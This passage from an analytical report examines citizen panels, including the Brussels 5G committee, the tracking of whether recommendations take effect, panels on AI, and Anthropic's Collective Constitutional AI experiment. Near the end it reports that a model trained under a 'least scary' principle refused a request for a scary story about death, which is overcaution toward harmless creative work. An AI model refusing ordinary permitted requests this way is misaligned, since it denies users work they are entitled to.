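Officials invited 10,000 residents aged 16 or over, including foreigners, and drew 45 by lot from those interested. Of these, 36 spoke French and nine Dutch, according to CIRB's *Brussels residents invited to have their say on 5G* (2021). They joined the 15 members of the parliament's environment and energy committee and met between 29 April and 5 June 2021.

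The two groups had different voting rights because the Belgian constitution allows only the bodies it names to exercise public power. Residents voted first, in secret, and their votes were advisory. The politicians then voted in public, and their votes decided whether the committee adopted a recommendation. If most politicians voted against the residents' majority or abstained, those politicians had to explain why.

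Eight politicians could therefore block a proposal that all 45 residents wanted, but the final report had to list the rejected proposals as well as the adopted ones, with the results of both votes. Two residents and two politicians, all chosen by lot, wrote the report with help from parliamentary staff.

The main dispute was about radiation from antennas. Brussels limited it to 6 volts per metre (V/m), which was too strict for the 5G networks that operators were building elsewhere in Belgium. The Brussels Times' *Brussels’ citizen committee brings city one step closer to 5G rollout* lists the committee's main recommendations:

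- raise the limit to 14.5 V/m, as a maximum
- set up public monitoring of the health effects of radiation
- look into 5G-free zones, so that researchers could compare them with the rest of the city
- charge the same local levies on antennas throughout Brussels, on the principle that the polluter pays.

The first recommendation was a bigger change than it looks, because the power of a radio wave rises with the square of its field strength. Going from 6 to 14.5 V/m allows almost six times as much power. That is still about an eighth of the power allowed under the World Health Organization's recommended maximum of 41.2 V/m.

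### What happened to the 5G recommendations

The parliamentary committee had six months to answer, or nine for recommendations that belonged to another committee. It had to give detailed reasons for taking up or refusing each recommendation, and present them at a public meeting with the residents. Its members could then question the minister or propose legislation, and the minister had to justify what the government had done about each one. The governments have also committed to this follow-up, according to the Parlement francophone bruxellois (2023), a smaller assembly for French speakers in Brussels that uses the same model.

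In the meeting described in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Deliberative Committees* (2023), politicians and ministers respond to the recommendations one by one. The residents then discuss the answers among themselves before telling the full meeting what satisfies them and what needs more attention. Without this private discussion, each resident would have to challenge a minister alone. The parliament pays the residents for the day, as it did for the earlier sessions (€73 each).

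The result is clearest for the radiation limit. The Brussels Times' *Brussels government approves increase in 5G radiation standards* reports that the government approved a draft law with limits of 14.57 V/m outdoors and 9.19 V/m indoors, which also cover radio and television antennas. Alain Maron, the environment minister, said the draft put the committee's essential recommendations into practice.

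The outdoor limit is almost exactly what the committee asked for, but this doesn't show that the committee caused it. The governing parties had themselves proposed 5G as a topic, knowing that new rules were coming, and lay members are unlikely to have arrived at a figure like 14.5 V/m without help. Government drafts from before April 2021 would be better evidence than the minister's statement. If they already contained 14.5 V/m, the committee may have made an existing plan easier to pass, but if they contained a different figure, the committee probably changed the plan.

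The other recommendations are harder to check. A short memo would be enough to show that officials had "looked into" 5G-free zones, and a monitoring system could be anything from one web page to a network of sensors. The follow-up meeting is most useful for recommendations like these, because residents can say whether the result is what they had in mind.

The argument continued after the committee's work. Mobile Europe's *Brussels will finally get 5G from September* reports that politicians were relieved when the region finally completed its rules. An environmental and health group and others challenged the amending law in court, and Belgium's constitutional court ruled on it (Cour constitutionnelle, 2024).

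Deadlines may also slip. A later committee considered residents' role in a crisis. Opening its follow-up meeting, the president of the French-speaking assembly said the committee had sat in the same chamber nearly 11 months earlier. If she was counting from the committee's final vote, the meeting was about two months late.

### Do politicians steer the residents?

The case for including politicians is that they become committed to the advice. They hear the arguments, vote on the result in public and then handle the follow-up themselves. They can also warn residents early that a proposal is outside the region's powers. Bertelsmann Stiftung considers recommendations "definitely" more likely to succeed when politicians take part. But its publication gives no adoption figures, and two of the three authors worked for the French-speaking assembly.

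Residents may defer to politicians, who speak for a living and know the law. Politicians also arrive with party positions to defend, and a member of a governing party chaired the 5G committee. The Brussels parliament tries to limit their influence by having three residents for every politician. Discussions take place in groups of seven or eight, each with about two politicians and a trained facilitator. The parliament also offers the politicians training in listening.

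Across the first five committees, 97% of participants agreed that the debates were respectful and took everyone's opinion into account. This is reassuring about civility but, as with the AI facilitators, it doesn't rule out that the debates were steered.

The voting records are more useful because they show how often residents and politicians disagreed. But if the two groups almost always agreed, the politicians may have been persuaded, the residents may have deferred to them, or proposals the politicians disliked may have been dropped in the table discussions before anyone could vote on them. Organisers could distinguish these cases by giving residents one session alone, after they have heard the evidence, to write a first list of proposals. Anyone could then compare this list with the final report.

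Some people in Brussels would prefer to give residents more power. The French-speaking assembly considered equal rights for residents and politicians when it reviewed its rules in 2022 and 2023, and later invited two constitutional scholars to discuss the idea (Parlement francophone bruxellois' *Suivi du groupe de travail « Commissions délibératives »*). Equal votes would stop eight politicians from blocking 45 residents, but the residents could then outvote all the politicians, who might feel little duty to carry out the result.

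The Brussels arrangement seems to suit decisions like the 5G limit, where the politicians on the panel had the power to act and residents could see how they voted. It is a poor choice when the politicians' own conduct is part of the subject. The South Australian jurors who distrusted their government's ability to run a nuclear waste facility would probably not have spoken more freely with ministers' colleagues on the panel.

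### The cost of ignoring a panel

Holding a panel may reduce political support if nothing comes of it. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, van Dijk and Lefevere ran an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. They compared political support after a decision made by elected representatives alone with support after a decision that involved a panel. Support tended to be higher than without a panel when the government fully adopted the panel's recommendations, but it was lower when the government did not adopt them.

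A government that asks for advice and then disregards it may end up worse off than if it had never asked. Organisers can use this risk to persuade a hesitant recipient to think about its reply early. It is also a reason for a recipient to decline a panel whose advice it does not intend to consider.

This result may not apply to real panels, because survey respondents pay attention to a panel that researchers have just told them about, whereas most of the public never hears of real ones. Boswell and colleagues found that public awareness of the British climate assembly was minimal, so ignoring it probably did the government little harm. Breaking the 2019 promise in France was more dangerous because the promise was famous.

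The two results also come from comparing full adoption with non-adoption, but governments mostly adopt some recommendations, change others and drop the rest. A refusal with good reasons may do less damage than silence, but this comparison can't show whether it does.

A government that fears a backlash if it rejects a panel's recommendations has a motive to narrow the remit or choose friendly experts, so that the panel recommends only what the government already wants. The stronger the government's advance commitment, the more closely outsiders should check the panel's question and evidence.

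### Support that outlasts one minister

A sincere commitment can disappear when someone changes jobs. After Climate Assembly UK, the chair of one of the six parliamentary committees that commissioned it kept raising its recommendations when questioning the government's climate plans. Chris Stark, one of the assembly's expert leads, also directed the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, and included some of the assembly's proposals in its advice. But some of the other committees elected new chairs, who offered little support. Boswell and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on a few champions in posts that change hands quickly.

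The French president's promise had a related weakness, because parliament had no part in the convention. Boswell and colleagues therefore advise organisers to consider every institution that a recommendation must pass through, and to include civil society as well as government. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025), from the London School of Economics and Dublin City University, draws on case studies in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden and also stresses the importance of strong political commitment.

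Brussels guards against political turnover better than most places because the duty to reply is in the parliament's rules, which also apply to future committees. The rules also forbid starting a panel less than nine months before a regional election. This gives a short panel just enough time to get an answer within six months from the politicians who sat on it, though a nine-month deadline could still run past the vote. But a new majority can change the rules, and 25 members abstained when parliament adopted them. Winning over a few of those members would probably protect the system better than adding another rule.

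Organisers can also keep a panel going after its final report. In Scotland the secretariat stayed on to promote the recommendations, and members met for an extra weekend to review the official response, as the French members did. Denmark went further by splitting its climate assembly into two phases that matched two rounds of government planning. Its 99 members made 117 recommendations in the first phase and 73 in the second. Recipients have more reason to take their first reply seriously if they know they will meet the same people again.

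Some of the French members founded a non-profit group, Les 150, to monitor their proposals, and the government later invited members to help turn proposals into policy. This kept up the pressure, but Boswell and colleagues question how long part of a panel can speak for all of it. The lottery made the original group resemble the country, but the members who stay active are self-selected. Former members have a stronger case for reporting whether the government did what the text asked than for negotiating a new text.

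### Implementation and influence in Gdańsk

Congruence, the match between advice and later policy, is the easiest result to count, but it can be misleading, as it was in Gdańsk. The city held Poland's first citizens' assemblies in 2016 and 2017, and its president said it would treat their recommendations as binding. Gąsiorowska counted about 75% of the recommendations as implemented, which looks like an excellent record.

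But that figure includes recommendations that went ahead for outside reasons. Gąsiorowska identified such reasons for 11% of all the recommendations and may have missed others, so the assemblies can take credit for at most about 64%. Almost a quarter of the recommendations were too general to assess.

Some recommendations covered measures the city had already planned or carried out before the assemblies met. One person involved said the city had used an assembly "in a little bit manipulative way" to win acceptance for ideas that were already likely to go ahead. Others thought the assemblies had sped up decisions that would have come anyway. Speeding up a decision is a real effect, but a much smaller one than "75% implemented" implies. Some recommendations did produce solutions that officials would not otherwise have devised.

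Neither the city nor the interest groups involved wanted to monitor implementation. That left nobody to enforce the promise to treat the advice as binding, and Gąsiorowska had to reconstruct the results years later. A weaker promise with a public record of each recommendation might have served the members better.

A low match can mislead too. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) separates congruence from two other consequences of a panel, consideration in the policy process and structural change. A ministry that studies a proposal, commissions figures on it and then refuses it has considered it, although congruence is zero. Structural change affects how institutions work, and a count of adopted recommendations would not include it. For example, three of Belgium's eight parliaments had written deliberative committees into their rules by January 2023.

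### Tracing each recommendation

Poole and Elstub's *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis* offers a more informative method than counting matches. They follow each recommendation separately through the policy process, which they compare to a series of filters. At each filter, an authority may accept the recommendation, reject it, ignore it or reconceptualise it, which means taking up the idea in a different form. They record what was dropped or changed, and where, how, why and by whom.

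They applied the method to a citizens' assembly on social care that House of Commons select committees commissioned. These committees examine the government's work but don't run services, so a recommendation could fail at more than one point. The committees might leave it out of their own report, or they might include it and the government might reject it. A single figure for "not implemented" would combine these two failures, although an organiser would need to fix different things in each case.

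Recommendations are easiest to miscount when officials reconceptualise them. Suppose a panel asks hospitals to publish their AI's errors every year, and the health ministry announces a "transparency programme" in which hospitals describe the software they use. The ministry will list the recommendation as accepted. A researcher who traces the recommendation can show that the ministry dropped the requirement to publish errors when it drafted its reply, and can ask the drafter why.

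Poole and Elstub worked from official reports and similar documents, which anyone can check and which don't depend on memory. But documents contain only the reasons that authorities were willing to publish. Interviews can add what happened in private, though officials may be too generous to the panel or to themselves. It is best to use both, and to interview opponents of a recommendation as well as its supporters.

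### A tracking table

The table below applies these ideas to the Brussels radiation limit and two invented recommendations on AI in hospitals.

| | Brussels: raise the radiation limit to 14.5 V/m | Invented: hospitals publish AI errors yearly | Invented: hospitals train staff to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Limit of 6 V/m, with new rules on the way. Earlier government drafts needed | No duty to publish. A ministry memo had advised against one | Ministry had already funded a course |
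| Reply | Accepted, according to the minister | Accepted for large hospitals only | Accepted |
| Reason | Allows 5G while protecting health | Small hospitals lack the staff | Fits current policy |
| Action | Draft law with 14.57 V/m outdoors and 9.19 V/m indoors | Regulation in force after 14 months | Course ran as planned |
| Evidence of influence | Weak: a close match and the minister's word | Fairly strong: a second memo cites the panel's vote and reverses the first | None: the course would have run anyway |

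A simple count would give the training course a full score and the publication of errors only half, even though the panel changed much more in the second case. To show this difference, somebody has to record the baseline before the panel's first session. Existing laws and budgets are easy to collect. To record unannounced plans, an organiser can ask officials to write down what they expect to do in the next two years if the panel never meets, and to leave the note with an independent person until the follow-up. Officials could exaggerate their plans to make the panel look unnecessary, but drafts and budget requests from the same period would help expose this.

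After that, the tracker should record the reply when it is due and check for action at set dates, perhaps after one and three years. A law that is still a draft after a year isn't a failure, and an adopted law may be weakened later. For a new technology, the table also needs a way to mark advice that events have made obsolete, so that a recipient gets neither blame nor credit for not acting on it.

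Evidence of influence takes the most work to gather. Useful signs include a change between drafts written before and after the panel's report, wording that appears first in the report and then in the policy, and an official who can describe the argument that changed a decision. The tracker should also check for other possible causes, such as a court ruling, a new EU law or a scandal in the same month, and the table should record any that would have been enough on its own. Effects on officials' thinking are easy to miss, and the London and Dublin review of 121 articles on climate and energy panels identified them as a gap in the research.

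The recipient should supply information for the table but not decide what goes in the last row, since it has an interest in appearing responsive. Former members have the opposite interest. A university team, an audit office or parliamentary staff would be more detached. The organisers need to set aside money for this work in the panel's original budget, because by the time the first reply arrives, the facilitators have usually moved on and there are no funds left to pay anyone to read it.

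## What citizen panels on AI have recommended

Citizen panels on AI have produced sensible but general advice, mostly for recipients who had not promised to respond. Three panels, in England, Belgium and French-speaking Switzerland, considered AI as a whole. The European Commission has also held two larger panels, on virtual worlds and on democracy, that raised similar questions.

| Panel | Commissioner | Members | Days | Output |
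|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Connected by Data, a non-profit group | 11 | 4 | 7 recommendations |
| EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | European Commission | 150 | 9 | 23 recommendations |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 | 6 | 9 key messages |
| EPFL assembly on AI, 2025 | AI centre of a Swiss university | 40 | 4 | 20 proposals |
| EU panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | 9 | 23 recommendations |

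### Three panels on AI

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. That same week, Connected by Data, which wants the public to have more say over data and AI, held the People's Panel on AI. Eleven people from across England spent four days questioning experts, going to public events around the summit and following the news from it. The group's *Annual Report 2023–24* lists the panel as one of two activities meant to influence that summit and later ones.

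The panel presented seven recommendations on 3 November. The governments had already published their joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, so the panel could comment on it but not change it. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that people from Google, Mozilla, the trade association techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, responded at the presentation. Davies asked the audience whether they could commit to championing any of the recommendations, a good question that would have been more useful before the panel met.

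The Belgian panel had government backing and more time. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians how they saw AI developing in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

The members' report, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024 as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, also explains how the panel worked. The organisers sent 16,200 letters and drew the panel from the 1,170 people who accepted. They deliberately over-represented the young, and 23 of the 60 members were aged 16 to 24. The panel met for three weekends between February and April, and only three members dropped out. Members tried 15 AI applications on the first day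 and chose their own sub-themes.

The panel's nine key messages cover work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control of AI decisions. Most come with a list of "avenues to explore". Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, describes the messages in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a general direction rather than technical recommendations or "highly specific measures". The members presented them on 25 May to the Belgian government, EU institutions, companies and civil society. A ministry official had guaranteed that the report would be forwarded to the political level, but nobody was required to respond to it.

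The third panel met in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI centre and the University of Geneva commissioned the panel. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed and ran it. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey about AI, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers drew the 40 members from this group.

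The members chose five issues and set objectives for each, then wrote proposals for society and for policymakers. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 20 proposals, though only 19 are numbered in the English translation. Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but there is no record that either agreed to take the proposals further. The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and explore how they might inform future debates.

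### Nine recommendations against the checklist

The table shows scores for three recommendations from each panel, with one column for each question on the drafting checklist. A score of 1 means the text answers the question, ½ means the answer is partial or has to be inferred, and 0 means there is no answer. A reason counts even if it appears in a nearby paragraph.

| Recommendation | Who | What | Scope | When | Why | Cost | Check | Total |
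|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People's Panel:** keep the panel going | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3½ |
| Fund retraining from employers | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 |
| Be transparent at all times | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| **Belgium:** treat deepfakes as high risk | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Let the EU verify training data | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3 |
| Relax the law on public investment in AI | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
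| **EPFL:** create a federal AI office | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Tax providers whose AI destroys jobs | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3½ |
| Secure long-term research funding | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2½ |

Another careful reader might change some totals by a point, and nine examples are too few to rank the panels. The columns are more informative than the totals. Eight of the nine examples give a reason, but only three mention who would bear a cost, and none has a deadline or names the body that should act.

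The People's Panel asked for somebody to keep it going. This was its easiest request to check, since anyone could see whether the panel still met, but the text doesn't specify whether the government or Connected by Data should pay. The recommendation on retraining "could include a tax pot" that employers would pay into. This names a payer, but "could" makes the fund optional, and even a tiny contribution would satisfy it.

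"Stakeholders acting with transparency at all times" scores lowest because it applies to everyone and names no specific action. In the much better example that follows it, members suggested something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models. It would protect a company's intellectual property, but others could open it when something went wrong. A facilitator would have needed to ask who keeps the recording, what counts as going wrong and who may open it. With those answers, this could have been the panel's most useful recommendation to a regulator.

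Belgium's message on deepfakes has one of the two highest scores. Members were surprised to learn that the EU's new AI Act classed deepfakes as low risk, and they wanted them classed as high risk. Anyone can check this by reading the law. The message loses marks because it adds "fake news" without defining the term and sets no date, though it calls the matter urgent. It also doesn't mention what the stricter category would cost companies that make deepfake tools.

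Under the proposal on training data, the data would be "available for verification by the European Union". Officials would first have to decide what to verify, because private information, copyrighted work and European values each require a different check. The proposal on investment would relax the law "for everything related to AI", but only for European companies. It doesn't specify which law or what should replace its present terms.

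Like the deepfake message, the EPFL assembly's call for a federal office for AI and new technologies is easy to check, since the office will either exist or not, but members proposed no budget or powers for it. The tax they proposed would fall on "providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". If a bank closed branches after buying an AI system, someone would have to decide whether the AI caused the closures and whether the bank or the software company was the provider.

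The proposal on research funding asks for "sustainable funding" and gives EPFL as its first example of a recipient. EPFL had commissioned the assembly, and a professor from its AI centre gave the introductory talk on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, so members may well have reached this view unaided. A finance minister could still dismiss the proposal as the host asking for money. An outside speaker on public spending would have made it easier to defend.

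### Why the advice stayed general

All three panels had very broad remits. The Belgian members covered nine subjects, from schools to warfare, in six days, an average of two thirds of a day each, including learning time. They admitted they had not reached "a fully developed vision" of the economic questions and proposed a separate panel on them. One member wondered whether it was too early to include that message in the report.

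The EPFL members left nearly all the drafting to the fourth and last day. Five groups had each spent part of the third day on one issue and its objectives. On the last day, the members wrote the proposals, debated them together, voted on which to keep and edited the wording on a large screen, which was a good safeguard because everyone could see each change as it happened. Unlike the French climate convention, the assembly seems to have had no lawyer or official checking the drafts. The Belgian members did hear experts' comments on their text, on their last weekend.

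Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The Belgian organisers steered members away from recommendations because AI was changing so fast that technical details might soon be obsolete. That concern is reasonable for advice about devices, as the Polish advice on stoves showed, but it doesn't justify leaving out a ministry's name or a reporting date.

The organisers also kept explanations of how AI works out of the discussions, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". Members can judge what matters to people without understanding software, but they need to know what the law already requires. Their clearest message came from learning how the AI Act classified deepfakes. They might have produced more messages like it if the organisers had given them a two-page summary of the Act's other main choices.

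The Belgian panel's timing limited what its advice could change. It first met two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. A press release from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, reported that there was still "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the Act. This finding was useful, but too late for the negotiators. How Belgium would enforce the Act was still undecided, so the panel could have considered that instead.

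The panel had one suitable target, the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which the organisers hoped to inspire. The agenda is a statement of priorities, so general messages are appropriate for it. But EU leaders adopted it on 27 June, about a month after the panel members presented their report, which left little time to use their recommendations. Belgium also held national elections that June, so a rule like the Brussels parliament's would have prevented this timetable.

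### Two panels with a clearer recipient

The European Commission's panels advised a body that writes policy, so they offer a partial test of whether advice is more specific when it goes to policymakers. In the panel on virtual worlds, 150 people from across the EU met for three weekends between February and April 2023. They considered which "vision, principles, and actions" should guide "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, including the metaverse, a proposed network of three-dimensional online spaces.

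Petit and Oleart (*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, 2026) attended every session of this panel and the Belgian one. The virtual worlds panel wrote 23 recommendations, each divided into "who", "what", "why" and a justification. This format resembles the drafting checklist, but most of the recommendations were still soft. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. Most of the others relied on cooperation or unspecified compliance.

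Giving members a form with a space for "who" evidently doesn't prepare them to fill in the rest. They can hardly choose a penalty while they are still unsure what they are regulating. Members of this panel put questions to experts on the third day but got answers only at the end of that day, alongside comic replies from an improv theatre group. During the last working session, one member asked for a definition of the metaverse.

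The timing was better than in Belgium. The Commission published its policy on virtual worlds in July 2023, less than three months after the panel ended, and held an online feedback event for members in February 2024. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission acknowledged the panel in the policy document but mostly kept the panel's advice separate, citing it on specific points or to support its own arguments. It is therefore unclear whether the panel changed anything.

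The latest EU panel considered how to make democracy more resilient, and AI was only one of its topics. The others included political transparency, social media, civic education, inequality and crisis preparedness, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. About 150 members met from September to November 2026 and gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, a Commission executive vice-president. One of their four priority areas is information and technology. In this area, they want reliable information, safe online spaces, media literacy and proper management of the risks of new technologies (Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*).

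The members began drafting at their second session in October, about a month before the end, so they had more time to revise than the Swiss assembly did. But iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* (2026) points out that handing over recommendations does not alone lead to new rules. The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work and build on its European Democracy Shield, which it had presented a year earlier. Virkkunen said they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. She may have been polite, or the panel may have told the Commission what it already believed. Members finished on 22 November, so it is too early to judge the result.

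Anyone in the EU could also contribute online. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *How can we strengthen democracy today?*, these contributions were meant to inform the panel, but the website accepts them until December. Any submitted after the final session cannot have reached the panel's members.

### Concerns that did not reach the text

When a panel has a broad remit and short drafting sessions, its recommendations can also leave out concerns that members raised. The evaluator of the People's Panel noted that one member was surprised by how few of the group's concerns appeared in the final text. On the morning of their presentation, the members had listed topics they wanted to hear more about from the summit and the events around it, including AI and the climate, technologists' power, and practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. None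 of the seven recommendations directly mentions any of these.

Something similar may have happened in Switzerland. In the EPFL survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI more than twice as often as preventing unemployment. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to losing control of AI. Members called for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity" of AI systems, but only in the report's preamble, which the organisers compiled from closing remarks. The members were not the survey respondents, so they may have had different priorities, and they may also have found retraining easier to write about in a day.

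This matters particularly for frontier AI, because the risks that are hardest to turn into a proposal are the first to disappear from a rushed text. The list of unresolved points would preserve them, and software can help compile it. The Belgian organisers recorded some discussions and had the language model GPT-4 summarise them, and the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes. Individual microphones worked well, but recordings from laptops in the middle of the table were sometimes useless. Petit and Oleart, however, call the transcription test unsuccessful. Even a partial record would let members compare what they had said with what they were about to approve.

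### Were the panels "citizenwashing"?

Petit and Oleart judge the Belgian and virtual worlds panels much more harshly. They call them "citizenwashing", which means appearing to act for the public without seriously considering its views. In their view, the organisers treated the growth of both technologies as inevitable and chose speakers and questions that led members towards existing EU policy, which large technology companies had helped to shape.

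Some of their evidence is serious. The Belgian panel heard more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or critical digital rights groups. Members were very critical of AI in early sessions, so the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this view. A moderator also cut off a member who asked why a discussion of AI in war had covered Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. At the virtual worlds panel, members watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault with no critical speaker to respond to it.

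The change of speakers makes one of the Belgian results hard to interpret. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the panel, and their worry about it fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers took this to confirm that panels transform their members' attitudes, but it could also reflect who spoke last. The EPFL members became more favourable to AI too, which suggests that learning about the subject may have this effect. However, their main expert worked at an AI centre. A panel that heard an even mix of enthusiasts and critics throughout would be a better test.

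The claim that the Belgian members ended up endorsing business-friendly policy is less convincing. Petit and Oleart write that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the economic part, with little attention to social or environmental effects. The members did want more investment, but they also called monopolies a possible danger to democracy, suggested taxing profits from AI, and raised the idea of a universal basic income. They devoted one of their nine messages entirely to the environment, proposed financial penalties for AI that fails an environmental assessment, and wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules.

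Observation alone also cannot show what members would have written after hearing other speakers. It is a good way to notice an interrupted question or a one-sided video, which are faults whether or not they changed the outcome. The term "citizenwashing" also implies that the organisers did not intend to listen, which is hard to establish. A simpler explanation for much of what happened is that the Belgian ministry wanted a public discussion of AI during the country's presidency and had not worked out what anyone would do with the result.

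### What the organisers were trying to do

The organisers can reply that they never set out to write policy. The Belgian team wanted a "message to society, not just political players", and Missions Publiques counts it as an achievement that members produced a vision instead of a list of recommendations. The EPFL centre sees informing the public about AI as part of its mission. Connected by Data wanted ordinary people to have a voice in a week when companies and governments dominated the discussion. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told Connected by Data's panel that people had heard plenty from technologists and politicians but not enough from the public.

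All three also wanted to show that lay people can handle the subject, and they had some success. The Belgian members' belief that citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. This measures only their confidence, but the text contains better evidence of their competence. One member raised two objections to making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage that a ministry's economists might also have raised: it is unclear whether the polluter is the developer or the user, and the rule might mainly punish research.

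A panel with only these aims need not set deadlines, but the organisers were inconsistent about their aims. The EPFL centre promised "concrete proposals for political authorities", so it is fair to ask whether an authority could act on them. In Belgium, the presidency's coordinator said in Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* that the panel had produced "a number of concrete directions", and one member hoped for "concrete actions". The members wrote in their introduction, "Now we expect decision makers to do their share of the work."

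## Deliberation whose recipient is an AI company

A company that trains an AI model can carry out some public advice without a new law or anyone else's consent. It can add a rule to the document that guides the model's training, and outsiders can then test whether the new model's answers have changed. But the company has more control than most bodies that commission deliberations. It usually picks the question, interprets the public's answers and decides what to do with them, and it has no obligation to respond.

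Three exercises differed in how much discussion they involved. Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, OpenAI ran its collective alignment survey in 2025, and Stanford University held a forum on AI agents with six companies in November 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Stanford and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 in the US | About 1,000 in 19 countries | 503 in the US and India |
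| Discussion among them | No | No | Yes, in small groups |
| Source of the questions | Anthropic and its partner, plus participants' own statements | OpenAI staff | Issues the industry was already considering |
| Who turned answers into rules | Staff of both organisations | Staff and an AI model | Each company, if it chose to |
| Disclosure about rejected input | Full voting data, with examples and reasons | Survey data and the main refusals | None in the organisers' announcement |

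### How 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic was training its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles its employees had compiled. It wanted to see what the public would write instead, so it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

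A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. People could take part only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because pilot participants recruited without it had submitted confused statements. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than discussing generative AI in the past month, so the sample probably leaned towards people who were already interested. A citizen panel would have dealt with the confusion by teaching people about the subject first.

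Participants used a version of the voting software Pol.is. They marked short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add their own after 30 votes. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person, so most people never saw most of the statements.

Participants in Anthropic's process could not question experts or answer one another's arguments. It was closer to a survey whose respondents helped write the questions, although *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's October 2023 post, calls it "online deliberation". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants deliberate with one another might have produced more considered views.

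### From votes to training principles

Staff then turned the votes into a constitution in four steps.

1. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, and also requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.
2. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares together.
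3. The researchers kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result was a list of 75 principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls this a kind of majority rule. That is partly fair, but multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement gives the smaller group considerable protection. The larger group had about 65% of the participants. If all of its members and half of the smaller group supported a statement, 82% of participants would agree with it, but its score would be only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it would fail. However, the method protects only groups that the software can detect from their votes,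 so a small minority inside either group is not protected.

The scoring also removed the hardest questions. The organisers' starting list included one statement that an AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should do the reverse. Participants divided over them, so neither qualified. The constitution contained no guidance on the conflict, and the researchers left trade-offs between principles to the model. A panel could have discussed when each should take priority, or published both positions with the vote.

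Some principles were very vague, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Others had effects that participants may not have intended. One principle favoured the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction, and a facilitator could have asked them which they meant.

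### How the two models compared

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model picks whichever of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle. Training then steers the model towards the kind of response the grader picks. Anthropic trained two small models this way, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same, so differences between them should come from the constitutions.

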